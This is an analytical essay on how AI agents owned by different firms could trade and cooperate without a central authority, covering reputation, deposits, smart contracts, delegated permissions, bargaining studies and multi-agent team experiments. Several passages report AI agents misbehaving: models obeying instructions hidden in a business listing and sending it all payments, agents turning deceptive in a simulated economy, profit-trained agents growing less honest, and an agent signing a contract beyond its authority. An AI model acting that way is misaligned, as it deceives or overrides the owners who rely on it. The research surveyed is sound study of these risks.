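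The victim also has to notice the breach, and B's firm may never find out that A's firm has sold a copy of the data. Suppose a copy sells for 40 and B's firm detects one leak in ten. With δ at 0.9, future purchases are worth 270 to A's firm, so it loses 27 on average by leaking. Since it gains 40 from the sale, it does better to leak.

### New names and copied agents

All this assumes that an agent that cheats can't return under a new name. If registering a new agent costs 1, B can take 70, keep the data, and register under another name to do the same next week. It then makes 69 a week instead of 20.

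Buyers can respond by treating strangers worse. With δ at 0.9, B would have to lose at least four weeks of profit each time it changed its name to make cheating unprofitable. Losing three weeks of profit would cost it about 49, just under the 50 it gains by cheating. However, every honest newcomer would also lose four weeks of profit. A deposit of 60 would have the same effect on cheating without the wait.

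Copies make this worse, because B's owner could run a hundred of them under different names and let one cheat while the other ninety-nine kept their good records. The copies could also trade with each other and leave good reviews.

The best remedy is to attach each agent's record to its owner. If buyers shun all hundred copies of an agent when one cheats, the owner risks future sales worth 18,000 to gain 50. Copying then makes the owner more careful. But someone has to check who owns each agent, so even enforcement without a central authority depends on a reliable register of owners.

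### A judge with no bailiffs

If B sells only once to each of a hundred buyers, a buyer it cheats has no future purchases to withhold as punishment. The next buyer has to refuse to deal with B instead, and to do that it needs to know what happened to the last one.

The economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled a solution in 1990. They had in mind the medieval fairs of Champagne and the "law merchant", the commercial customs that judges applied to disputes between traders. The judge in their model can't seize anything. He only keeps records, rules on complaints and answers questions. In the data trade, it would work like this:

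1. Before trading, A pays the judge a small fee to ask whether B has any unpaid judgments against it.
2. If B's record is clean, they trade.
3. If B cheats, A can complain, but only if it asked about B beforehand. Complaining also costs something.
4. If the complaint is justified, the judge orders B to pay damages.
5. B decides whether to pay. If it doesn't, the judge records the debt and reports it to anyone who asks.

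Suppose the award is 70 and B's future sales are again worth 180. B would rather pay the award than lose those sales, so it pays. Cheating would then gain B 50 but cost it 70, so B is better off not cheating. Any award between 50 and 180 has this effect.

Step 3 gives A a reason to buy the information, because without it A would have no right to complain and B could safely cheat. If B refuses to pay, later buyers can punish it by avoiding it, with no sacrifice to themselves, because a seller that has already lost its reputation has little reason to deliver.

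The model shows that such a system could work, but not that the medieval fairs ran this way. The judge also has more power than he appears to, since he could take a bribe to hide a debt or threaten to invent one.

In 2012 Weingast and Gillian Hadfield, who later proposed the register of agents, modelled what happens when victims disagree about what counts as a wrong. Their model has a seller, two buyers and no police. Suppose the seller, B, can gain 50 by padding its files with duplicates, but would lose 30 if one buyer left and 60 if both did. Only a joint boycott would deter it. Buyer A thinks a file with a fifth of its records duplicated is fraudulent, while the other buyer, D, thinks it is normal. If A leaves alone, it loses a supplier, and B still comes out 20 ahead by padding its files.

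A common body can help buyers coordinate by announcing what counts as a breach, such as more than 5% duplicates. Each buyer then knows when the others will leave. An agent may join a boycott over a wrong done to another because it wants that agent's support if it is wronged later. But buyers will ignore the body if its rulings rarely protect them, so it can't rule however it likes.

In both models, one body judges and the traders punish. This division is probably the most useful idea for supporters of a thin layer, because it gives agents most of what they want from a court without giving anyone the power to seize property. However, the punishment can't cost B more than its future trade is worth. If B could gain 200 from a single fraud and its future trade were worth less than that, the threat of a bad record wouldn't stop it.

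### Letting code take the deposit

A deposit works even on a seller that is about to leave. Blockchain designers call the deposit a "stake" and taking it away "slashing". The stake is usually held in a smart contract, a blockchain program like the one that held A's payment in the hash-locked exchange.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents vote on how to divide up the work, smart contracts record their decisions, and software carries them out. Each agent must have a human owner and put up a stake. It must also file a fingerprint of its activity log before anyone evaluates its work, so that it can't rewrite the log later. A monitoring program freezes agents that behave unusually. The design is supposed to make the society of agents serve human aims "without top-down rules".

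Like any sanction, the stake must be larger if some breaches go unnoticed. If the system detects 80% of B's breaches and takes the whole stake, B must put up more than 62.50 for the expected loss to exceed a gain of 50.

Code is good at punishing breaches it can detect directly, such as a late payment. It can't determine whether C checked the dataset honestly. If a smart contract gives B's deposit to A whenever C reports a bad file, A can bribe C to report a good one as bad. C could also put up a stake, but then someone has to check C's reports.

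Ruan and Zhang deal with this in stages. Software checks outputs that have exactly one right answer. For valuable tasks, several agents repeat the work and compare results, though Ruan and Zhang concede that agents running on the same language model may all make the same mistake. If the parties still disagree, people settle the dispute.

AgentCity has an Override Panel of at least five people, who can freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution. People also write the basic contracts, which no agent can change. So although AgentCity automates enforcement and some of the judging, it still has a central authority in the ordinary sense of the term.

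Someone could also bribe the panel. Ruan and Zhang calculate that, with the stakes they recommend, bribing enough members of a seven-member panel would cost at least five-sevenths of the disputed project's value. They call such a bribe irrational, but that depends on what the briber can gain. If the project is worth 10,000, paying about 7,100 makes sense for someone who can gain 8,000.

The idea is also untested. *AgentCity* describes plans for 40 runs with 200 agents in the main experiment, but has no results beyond pilots with five agents. A program will replace the human panel in the tests, which will make the judging more consistent than it would be in practice.

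*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a companion working paper that has not been peer reviewed, cites a simulated economy as a reason to want something stronger than reputation. In that simulation, 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and got rich much faster than the honest ones. Ruan would send disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a court run as a blockchain organisation, so a different body would judge them, but they would still need a judge. Both authors work for the NetX Foundation, and the companion paper builds its economy around a token called NETX, so they have an interest in the answer.

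Even perfect judging couldn't recover a loss beyond the deposit. If A's firm relies on B's bad data and loses 10,000, the smart contract can take only B's deposit of 60. B could deposit 10,000, but if its firm pays 5% a year for money, locking up that much for a week would cost about 10, half its profit on the sale. For most small trades, a deposit large enough to cover the worst case would cost too much.

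### What agents do when they can punish

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested contracts on agents that learn by trial and error, before language models came to dominate the field. The clearest example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. In the paper's version, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it loses nothing and the other loses 3.

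Now suppose they sign a contract under which a player who cheats pays the other 1.5. A player whose partner cooperates loses 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by cheating. If the partner cheats, the player loses 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by cheating. Cooperation is now better in either case, so both players should sign the contract and then cooperate.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that selfish agents will reach the best total outcome if one agent proposes the contract, any other agent can veto it, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. However, the proposer can keep the whole gain, and the result can fail if several agents make proposals.

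They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. In one, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and a contract lets the eaters transfer reward to the cleaners. With contracts, groups of every size reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. With a special training method, agents using contracts also matched or beat a single controller in almost all the harder games. But no agent could break a contract, because signing it changed the agent's rewards directly. The experiments show that agents can find good contracts when enforcement is perfect, but not where that enforcement would come from.

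*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do the enforcing themselves. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the agents. The group therefore earned the most if everyone gave everything, even though each agent did best by giving nothing.

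Agents also chose which of two groups to join. In one, they had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the other agent, and each token spent on reward gave it 1. Agents in the other group could not reward or punish each other.

Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time and gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people gave in a similar experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose that group 28% of the time and gave 5.4 tokens. Choosing the group with sanctions didn't guarantee large contributions, since one version of o3-mini always chose it but gave only 11.1 tokens.

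People had mostly punished each other, whereas every model favored rewards. Since the agents chose their own groups, the experiment can't show that sanctions caused the generosity. Models already inclined to cooperate may have chosen the group with sanctions. Some results for the reasoning models also come from a single run, and all the models are now old.

Two later experiments suggest that punishment can backfire. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared games with and without costly punishment. Being able to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions collapsed most steeply in the models that punished most.

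*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found a small drop in contributions at every size of model tested. Agents that gave more tended to receive more punishment, which seems unlikely to encourage giving. Revenge doesn't seem to explain the punishment, because being punished in one round had almost no effect on how much an agent punished in the next.

Tewolde and colleagues compared other ways to sustain cooperation, using six models in four games. On their scale, 0 means everyone cheats and 1 means everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 with no help, 0.59 when they kept the same partner, and 0.80 with contracts that moved payments automatically. They averaged 0.70 when they could hand control to a third party that made moves for them.

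When partners changed and records were visible, the models scored only 0.32, and 0.23 when they could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners. They punished known cheats but treated strangers better than agents that had just cooperated. This suggests that a public register will not work like the law merchant without further effort, because the judge's records sustain trade only if traders respond to them sensibly.

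The experiment also varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, which made little difference when partners stayed the same. This is consistent with the repeated-game condition. Cheating gained 1 and each later round of cooperation was worth 1, so the threshold for δ was 0.5, well below every value tested.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studies the situation closest to the data trade. Ng and Shen put 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 in a market with three goods. Each agent could make one good but gained only from consuming the other two. An agent could accept a trade, refuse it, or take the other side's goods and send nothing. Over 200 rounds, they added 16 agents that always cheated. The table shows the average honest agent's total gain.

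| Mechanism | How it worked | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Third party | Completed a trade if both sides handed it over | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents dropped cheats and sought new partners | 1,352 |
| Central regulator | Monitored everyone, then warned, fined and suspended cheats | 1,288 |
| No formal mechanism | Agents could talk and remember past trades | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
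| Public reputation | A score that everyone could see | 1,105 |
| Judge | Heard complaints for a fee of 1 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | Spend 1 to take 3 from another agent | 685 |

The market kept going without any formal mechanism, even though its agents were told to care only about themselves. Memory and gossip seem to have been enough to sustain it. The regulator, the closest thing here to a central authority, did only 7% better, though it spread the gains most evenly. Each result comes from a single run, so the 7% difference may be due to chance.

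The market did worse with a judge than without one. Victims could pay a fee of 1 to seek 3 in compensation, but they rarely complained, apparently because they would be fined if the complaint failed. Ng and Shen attribute the failure of paid punishment to agents that left the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because a market where nobody chose to punish should have done about as well as one where punishment wasn't available. Perhaps some agents wasted money punishing honest ones, as in the public goods games.

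The third party did best because neither side could cheat once both had handed the trade to it. But it was built into the simulation, so it was free to use and never lied. It also never had to judge quality, because all units of a good were identical. A market with a third party like this has already solved most of its enforcement problem.

Contracts worked well in Tewolde and colleagues' study but badly in Ng and Shen's. One likely reason is the effort Ng and Shen's agents had to spend proposing, reviewing and signing each contract. They completed less than a quarter as many trades as agents with no formal mechanism. Owners who want their agents to enforce obligations should probably give them simple rules, such as never dealing with a seller that has an unpaid judgment, rather than rely on them to decide when to punish.

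### When the agent has nothing to lose

If B causes a loss of 10,000 and has only its deposit, somebody else has to pay. For this reason, Ruan and Zhang direct AgentCity's sanctions at the human owner, though the smart contracts can reach only what the owner has put into the system. A's firm has to go to court to collect from the owner's bank account.

Courts have been reluctant to excuse owners who blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

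A harder case is an agent that exceeds its authority. Suppose B's owner allows B to sign contracts worth up to 80, and B signs one for 10,000. The owner will say it never agreed to the contract, and A's firm will say it had no way to know B's limit. Courts in many countries would ask whether the owner had made B appear to have the authority. A's firm could avoid this dispute by asking for a signed mandate before trading.

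Nobody will sue over a file that cost 70, so small trades will still depend on deposits, records and the hope of more business. But courts make a great difference to large trades. A firm with assets of a million has good reason to supervise an agent that could lose them, even if nobody ever sues.

This reason no longer holds if B's owner is a company with no assets except B and a deposit of 60. A court could find that company liable for 10,000 and still collect almost nothing, because the law generally protects the people behind a company from its debts. A's firm can protect itself without any authority's permission by refusing to deal with uninsured sellers. The people whose details are in the dataset can't protect themselves this way, because they never dealt with B.

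## Whether one layer can serve agents of unequal power

So far A and B have been roughly equal. In practice, one may have a much better model, a richer owner, or the means to break into the other's computers. An exchange layer gives both the same identity checks, messages and records. Whether that is enough depends on whether they differ in skill, in what their owners permit, or in their power to bargain or fight.

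### Different skills

Differences in skill mostly give agents a reason to trade. Agent A hires agent C because C is better at testing data, and the layer only has to help them find each other.

*Federation of Agents* (Giusti, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, developed at the physics laboratory CERN. Each agent publishes a "capability vector". Its main part is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a written description of what the agent can do, so that agents with similar abilities get similar numbers. The vector also covers specific skills, speed and computing needs, permissions, and the rules the agent follows. Its version number goes up whenever the agent changes.

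An orchestrator then scores each agent for each task by multiplying four numbers, for ability, permission, resources and rules. Suppose A's firm wants an agent to look for duplicates. C scores 0.9 for ability, 1 for permission, 0.8 for resources and 0.9 for rules, so its overall score is about 0.65. A rival scores 0.95 for ability but isn't allowed to read personal data, so it scores 0 for permission and therefore 0 overall. The orchestrator also weights the overall scores by past performance.

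On 1,000 difficult medical conversations, a team of four small models matched in this way scored 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was 13 times the score of the best single model, which must have scored about 0.01. Assigning tasks at random did much worse, so the matching seems to help, but 0.13 is still a poor score.

The four models also belonged to one team and had no reason to lie about themselves, but C might. Its vector depends on its own description, so an owner who wants more business can describe a mediocre agent as an expert. Giusti and colleagues leave this problem open, though they suggest testing agents in a sealed environment and plan to add verifiable proof of ability.

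False claims work on some agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. Up to 100 customers sought Mexican food or building work from up to 300 businesses. When some businesses added fake awards or invented reviews to their descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent those businesses noticeably more money. When a business hid instructions to the customer's agent in its description, GPT-4o and the two small models often sent that business all their payments.

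Unchecked claims therefore harm the owners of weak agents most. A better layer would record test results next to the claims. Someone could plant 50 duplicates in a file, send it to C as an ordinary job and publish how many C found. The result should apply only to the version of C that took the test, because C's owner could switch to a cheaper model the next day. Tests would also help honest newcomers, since Giusti and colleagues expect agents with unusual skills to get little work until they have a record. The tester would need people's trust but not power over anyone.

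### Different permissions

An agent's skill does not show what it is allowed to do. When agents hire other agents, each can pass on part of its own authority, and that part should get smaller at each step down the chain. Suppose A has bought the dataset and hires C to clean it, and C hires a third agent, E, to check the addresses.

| Agent | Gets its authority from | May read | May spend | Until | May hire others |
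|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its firm | The whole file | 80 | Friday | Yes |
| C | A | The whole file | 8 | Thursday | Yes |
| E | C | The addresses | 2 | Wednesday | No |

Each permission carries the signature of whoever gave it. When E asks for the addresses, the service that stores the file checks all three signatures and allows only what every permission in the chain allows. If C writes E a permission to spend 20, E can still spend only up to 8, because that is the most C could give.

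Checking each link isn't quite enough for money, because C could hire three helpers and let each spend 5. Each limit is below 8, but together they come to 15, so the payment service also has to keep a running total of what everyone spends under C's permission.

Suppose the firm cancels A's authority. C and E have to stop too, even if the firm has never heard of E. If A cancels only C's permission, E has to stop but A can carry on. The services could check for cancellations each time an agent uses a permission, which is safest but stops all work when the list of cancellations is unavailable. They could instead accept permissions that last an hour and need renewing. E might then keep working for up to an hour after the firm cancels A's authority. If each permission could outlast the one above it, the delay could reach three hours, an hour for each link.

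Cancelling a permission can't make E forget addresses it has already read or recover money it has spent. It also doesn't cancel debts, so A's firm still has to pay C for the work C finished on Monday.

The orchestrator in the CERN system does a simple version of this check when it assigns work, using a permission score. But each agent lists its own permissions in the same profile as its skills, so between strangers, whoever granted the permissions would need to sign them.

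A thin layer can handle differences in authority well. The same check works for a limit of 80 and a limit of 8 million, and nobody needs power over the agents, because each owner restricts only its own money and files. The check also works when E is far cleverer than A, as long as E can reach the file only through the service.

### When the strong can simply take

If agent E can break into the service, permissions no longer limit what it can do there. Trade has the same weakness. Agent A offers 70 for the dataset because it can't get the data without paying.

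Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, model an economy in which a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and each agent can use only a limited amount, since otherwise the strongest would take everything. The strongest agent picks the goods it likes best, the next strongest picks from the rest, and so on. The result is an equilibrium because no agent wants anything that it is strong enough to take.

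The result is also efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off. The strongest agent already has its favourite goods, so any change to them would hurt it. The second strongest has the best of what is left, so the same is true of its goods, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker agent in turn.

In the data trade, A takes the file without paying if it is stronger. If B is stronger, it keeps the file and also takes A's money. The file is worth 100 to A and only 50 to B, so B keeping it wastes 50 of value. That outcome is still Pareto efficient, because A has nothing left to offer and giving A the file would make B worse off.

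Piccione and Rubinstein partly meant to show that economists prove little when they praise markets as "efficient". In one of their examples, merchants use gold to buy houses from a chief. The richest merchant gets his favourite house, the next richest gets the best of the rest, and so on, exactly as if the merchants had ranked themselves by strength. Efficiency is therefore not enough to justify an exchange layer, and requiring everyone to pay won't help an agent whose owner has no money.

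The jungle leaves out things that matter in practice, such as the effort of taking goods and the need to produce them first. B would be foolish to spend months collecting data that A could take without giving anything in return, which is probably the best reason to prefer trade. Richter and Rubinstein (2024) also mention gentler forms of power, including rank, seniority and rhetoric, in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, a book chapter based on the earlier article. Hiding instructions in a restaurant's description is a crude form of rhetoric that works on language models.

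In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) studies what happens when taking does require effort. He defines anarchy as a system in which people can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each person divides their effort between producing and fighting. He says this order can be stable, but it is fragile and may give way to a hierarchy.

The stability depends on how much a lead in fighting effort is worth. Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the efforts of two sides. The first side's chance of winning is

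*p* = *F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*)

The number *m* measures how decisive an advantage is. *The theory of contests* includes the simplest version, in which *m* is 1 and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that *p* can also be the share of the prize that a side wins. Suppose two owners fight over all the income in a market, one starts with twice as much as the other, and each always spends the same fraction of its income on fighting. The table shows how their positions change.

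| *m* | *p* for the side with twice the effort | Its lead after one round | Its lead after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 89% | 8 to 1 | 512 to 1 |

When *m* is 0.5, the weaker side catches up. When *m* is 3, it has almost nothing left after two rounds, and even a lead of 10% would grow to more than 2,000 to 1 in four. Hirshleifer reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which contestants choose how hard to fight. He finds that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. An owner will switch off an agent that costs more to defend than it earns.

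Nobody has measured *m* for AI agents. It may well be high for break-ins, because an attacker who finds one flaw that the defender has missed can copy everything. The sealed programs that Miller and Drexler wanted would lower *m*, since extra effort doesn't help an attacker when there are no flaws to find. But they protect only what is inside the layer, and B's server is usually outside it.

### Bargaining with a better agent

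Even when nobody can steal, a better agent may get a better price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025 with 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each employee got a budget of $100 and told Claude which belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. Agents then listed the items, haggled and closed deals over the company's chat system without consulting the employees. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

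Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, and nobody knew which model they had.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The price therefore differed by about $5, a quarter of the $20 average, depending on whether the seller or the buyer had the better agent. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

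The owners didn't seem to notice, and rated deals by either model as almost exactly fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few people, the survey could also have missed a modest preference for Opus. Still, an owner could easily miss a loss like this, because the person who got $38 for the bike never sees the sale at $65.

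Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't help either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they started with higher asking prices. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so real markets could be much harsher. Anthropic also sells both models, and the result gives customers a reason to buy the more expensive one.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that bigger models generally bargain better. It found that the seller's model affects the price much more than the buyer's, whereas Project Deal found that the two had nearly equal effects. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), three leading models bargained with each other. Gemini-3-Pro got 66.7% of the gains from trade when it was buying, and Qwen3-Max got only 27.3% when it was selling. If B got the same share as Qwen3-Max in the data trade, the price would fall from 70 to about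 64.

GPT-5.2 got 37.9% as a buyer against a copy of itself but 54.7% against the other two models. An agent's bargaining strength therefore depends on its opponent, so a certificate that gave each agent a single score would be misleading.

The agents in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) made little use of a strong position. Their prompts specified which side had more bargaining power, but prices mostly ended up near one edge of the possible range regardless of which side that was. If that is still true of newer models, an owner's wealth may matter less in a negotiation than the quality of its agent. But owners can train their agents, and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training for profit made agents stronger and less honest. When buyers and sellers trained together, prices moved in the sellers' favour and the two sides gained less in total than without training.

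In Magentic Marketplace, speed was another source of power. Customers' agents took the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the first proposal was 10 to 30 times as likely to win as a later one, a bigger advantage than any other they measured. Customers' total gains fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result when they were simply given the three most suitable businesses.

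These models are old, and newer ones may be more patient. But the market gave every business the same tools, and a rich firm could still have won most of the sales by buying faster servers. This kind of advantage is fairly easy to remove. The layer could hold all proposals for thirty seconds and then deliver them together in random order. It could also publish recent prices, so that someone who got $38 for a bike could find out that similar ones sell for $65. Neither change requires an authority, though whoever runs the layer has to want to make it.

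### What would help the weaker side

Krier's plan for large-scale bargaining depends on everyone having a good agent, so he wants governments or charities to guarantee a basic one, much as courts provide public defenders. He compares the scheme to Sweden's school vouchers. People would get generous credits for needs such as health care and legal help but none for parking disputes. Alternatively, everyone could get an allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so officials wouldn't have to decide what is essential.

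A basic agent would help people who would otherwise have none, but it would do much less to narrow the gap between agents. Haiku is a capable negotiator, and its owners lost money because the other side had Opus. If the government gave everyone Opus, the rich would buy something better. Krier expects the gap to close as agents get cheaper, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. That could be right, because good bargaining can win only so much. For example, B's firm won't knowingly sell for less than 50, however clever A is.

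He also relies on competition, and expects people to identify bad agents quickly and abandon them. Project Deal is evidence against this, since people can't abandon an agent for losing them money if they don't know it has. Published prices would probably help them more than vouchers would.

Weak agents can also bargain as a group. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents form a group almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's extra pollution. This works if the factory needs all of them, but the group has little power if the factory can move to the next town. Sellers can use the same method to overcharge everyone else, so somebody has to decide which groups are unions and which are cartels.

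Pooling can help in a fight too. Suppose one agent puts in an effort of 2 and two others put in 1 each. If we extend Hirshleifer's formula to three sides, each weak agent has a 10% chance of winning when *m* is 3. If the two combine and split the prize, they match the strong agent, and each can expect a quarter of the prize. When *m* is 0.5, each could expect 29% by fighting alone, so pooling would slightly reduce their share. Weak agents therefore have most reason to unite when force is most decisive. But they still face Hobbes's problem, because they have to trust each other to split the prize.

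A better agent or a bargaining group can't stop an agent's owner from stealing a dataset instead of paying for it. A layer can make theft harder with sealed programs and signed permissions, and a federation can expel a thief it catches, but a thief who has copied a valuable dataset may not care about being expelled. Krier leaves this problem to the state, which he thinks should forbid certain uses of agents outright, including fraud and attacks on hospital computers. Limits on force have to apply even to people who never agreed to them, and only an authority can impose such limits.

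Hirshleifer's formula suggests that such an authority would need the least effort where people need it most. To win nine fights out of ten, it would have to put in 81 times its opponent's effort if *m* is 0.5, but only about twice as much if *m* is 3. Unfortunately, a private company could gain the same control with the same effort, and the biggest AI developers might have the resources to do so.

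## Whether agents without a leader get the work done

Stopping a thief requires authority over people who never agreed to it, but an orchestrator doesn't need that power to run a project. The case for an orchestrator depends on whether teams work better with one, which researchers can test.

Nearly all tests so far use agents that share one goal, as if a single firm owned them. No agent gains when another fails, so none has a reason to lie about its work or sell a copy of the data. The results can help a firm organise a hundred of its own agents, but they can't show how to govern agents with rival owners, because those agents might work very well under a leader and still cheat each other over payment.

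### When a team beats one agent

One of the broadest comparisons comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The nine models came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5. Every structure had the same tools, the same instructions and the same total budget for reasoning. A job could go to a single agent or to one of four kinds of team:

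- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the parts, checks what comes back and combines it.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents can talk to each other, and they debate in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

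The table shows how often each structure succeeded on five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

On the sixth set, which involved typing commands to a computer, the centralised team managed 28% and a single agent 34%.

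Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are separate. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through the company's filings and a third works out the effect on its operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another and tends to run out of budget before it has looked widely enough.

Crafting is the opposite. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks on a grid and presses a button. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. Their discussion used up the token budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per task. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, so it could use nearly 670 tokens per turn. The centralised team took about 28 turns and could use only about 170 tokens in each.

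This problem is worse in larger teams, because the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need 157 turns, which would leave about 30 tokens for each turn. A firm can raise the token budget, but it would then pay for many more messages between agents.

Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. Centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and decentralised ones 47.7%, so using an orchestrator instead of a debate among equals made no real difference. Whether the task could be split up mattered much more.

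When a single agent could already succeed more than about 45% of the time, adding others usually made results worse. This was the most robust finding in the study, though the decentralised team's result on office work is an exception.

A leader doesn't have to be the most capable model on the team. In web research, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator outperformed those with weak workers and a strong orchestrator in all three model families.

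### Why checking stops errors from spreading

In the study's best-known result, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 compared with a single agent, and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4.

A checking step can make a large difference because without one, every mistake ends up in the final report. Suppose four agents each analyse a quarter of a dataset, and each has a 10% chance of getting its part badly wrong. If the system simply joins their answers, the report has no bad mistakes 66% of the time. If an orchestrator first catches three-quarters of the mistakes, the figure rises to 90%.

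Checking results is more useful when agents build on each other's work. Suppose one agent reports 1,000 customers but misses that 200 are duplicates. Another agent uses that figure to estimate sales, and a third uses the sales estimate to decide how much stock to order. Someone who catches the duplicates before passing on the first figure also prevents the errors in the sales estimate and the stock order.

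The checker does not have to be a leader, though the orchestrator checked best. The independent teams had no checking, not even a vote, so comparing them with centralised teams mostly measures the value of checking. Decentralised teams, whose members checked each other, amplified errors 7.8 times, which closes nearly three-quarters of the gap between independent and centralised teams. Agents overlooked something they should have remembered in 24.1% of cases in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones.

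Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the agents' logs, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed at 63% of their tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents. Once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, error amplification didn't significantly predict how well a team did.

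### Dividing the work in advance

Even if a team makes no more mistakes than a single agent, it may not finish any sooner. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured this with teams of up to five agents running on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each team had to write twenty small pieces of code. In the easiest version, eighteen pieces didn't depend on any others. In the hardest, sixteen formed a chain, each needing the one before.

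An old rule in computing, Amdahl's law, limits what any team can achieve. If *p* is the share of the work that agents can do at the same time and *s* is the number of agents, the most they can speed up the job is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one when *p* is 0.9, and at most 1.2 times as fast when *p* is 0.2, even with a leader.

In one experiment, the agents received their tasks in advance, and the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. In the other, the agents chose their own tasks and talked to each other as they worked. The median team there was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times the speed, and failed 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for the team with preassigned tasks.

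Self-organised agents lost time by editing the same files, replacing code that a teammate had already finished, and starting on pieces before the earlier ones existed. Three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting task in the first round, and one planned to round to three decimal places while another planned on two. Self-organised agents also sent many more messages and spent more rounds getting nothing done. One Claude agent announced in thirteen consecutive rounds that it was still blocked.

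These figures probably overstate how well the self-organised teams did. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the time limit and left out those that kept failing. Only self-organised teams needed repeats, 91 in all.

Self-organisation did help with slow agents, because a faster agent could pick up a stuck agent's unfinished work, whereas a preassigned team had to wait. In a typical round, the slowest agent in a preassigned team finished 2.64 seconds later than average, compared with 1.42 seconds in a self-organised team. That advantage was much too small to make up for the confusion.

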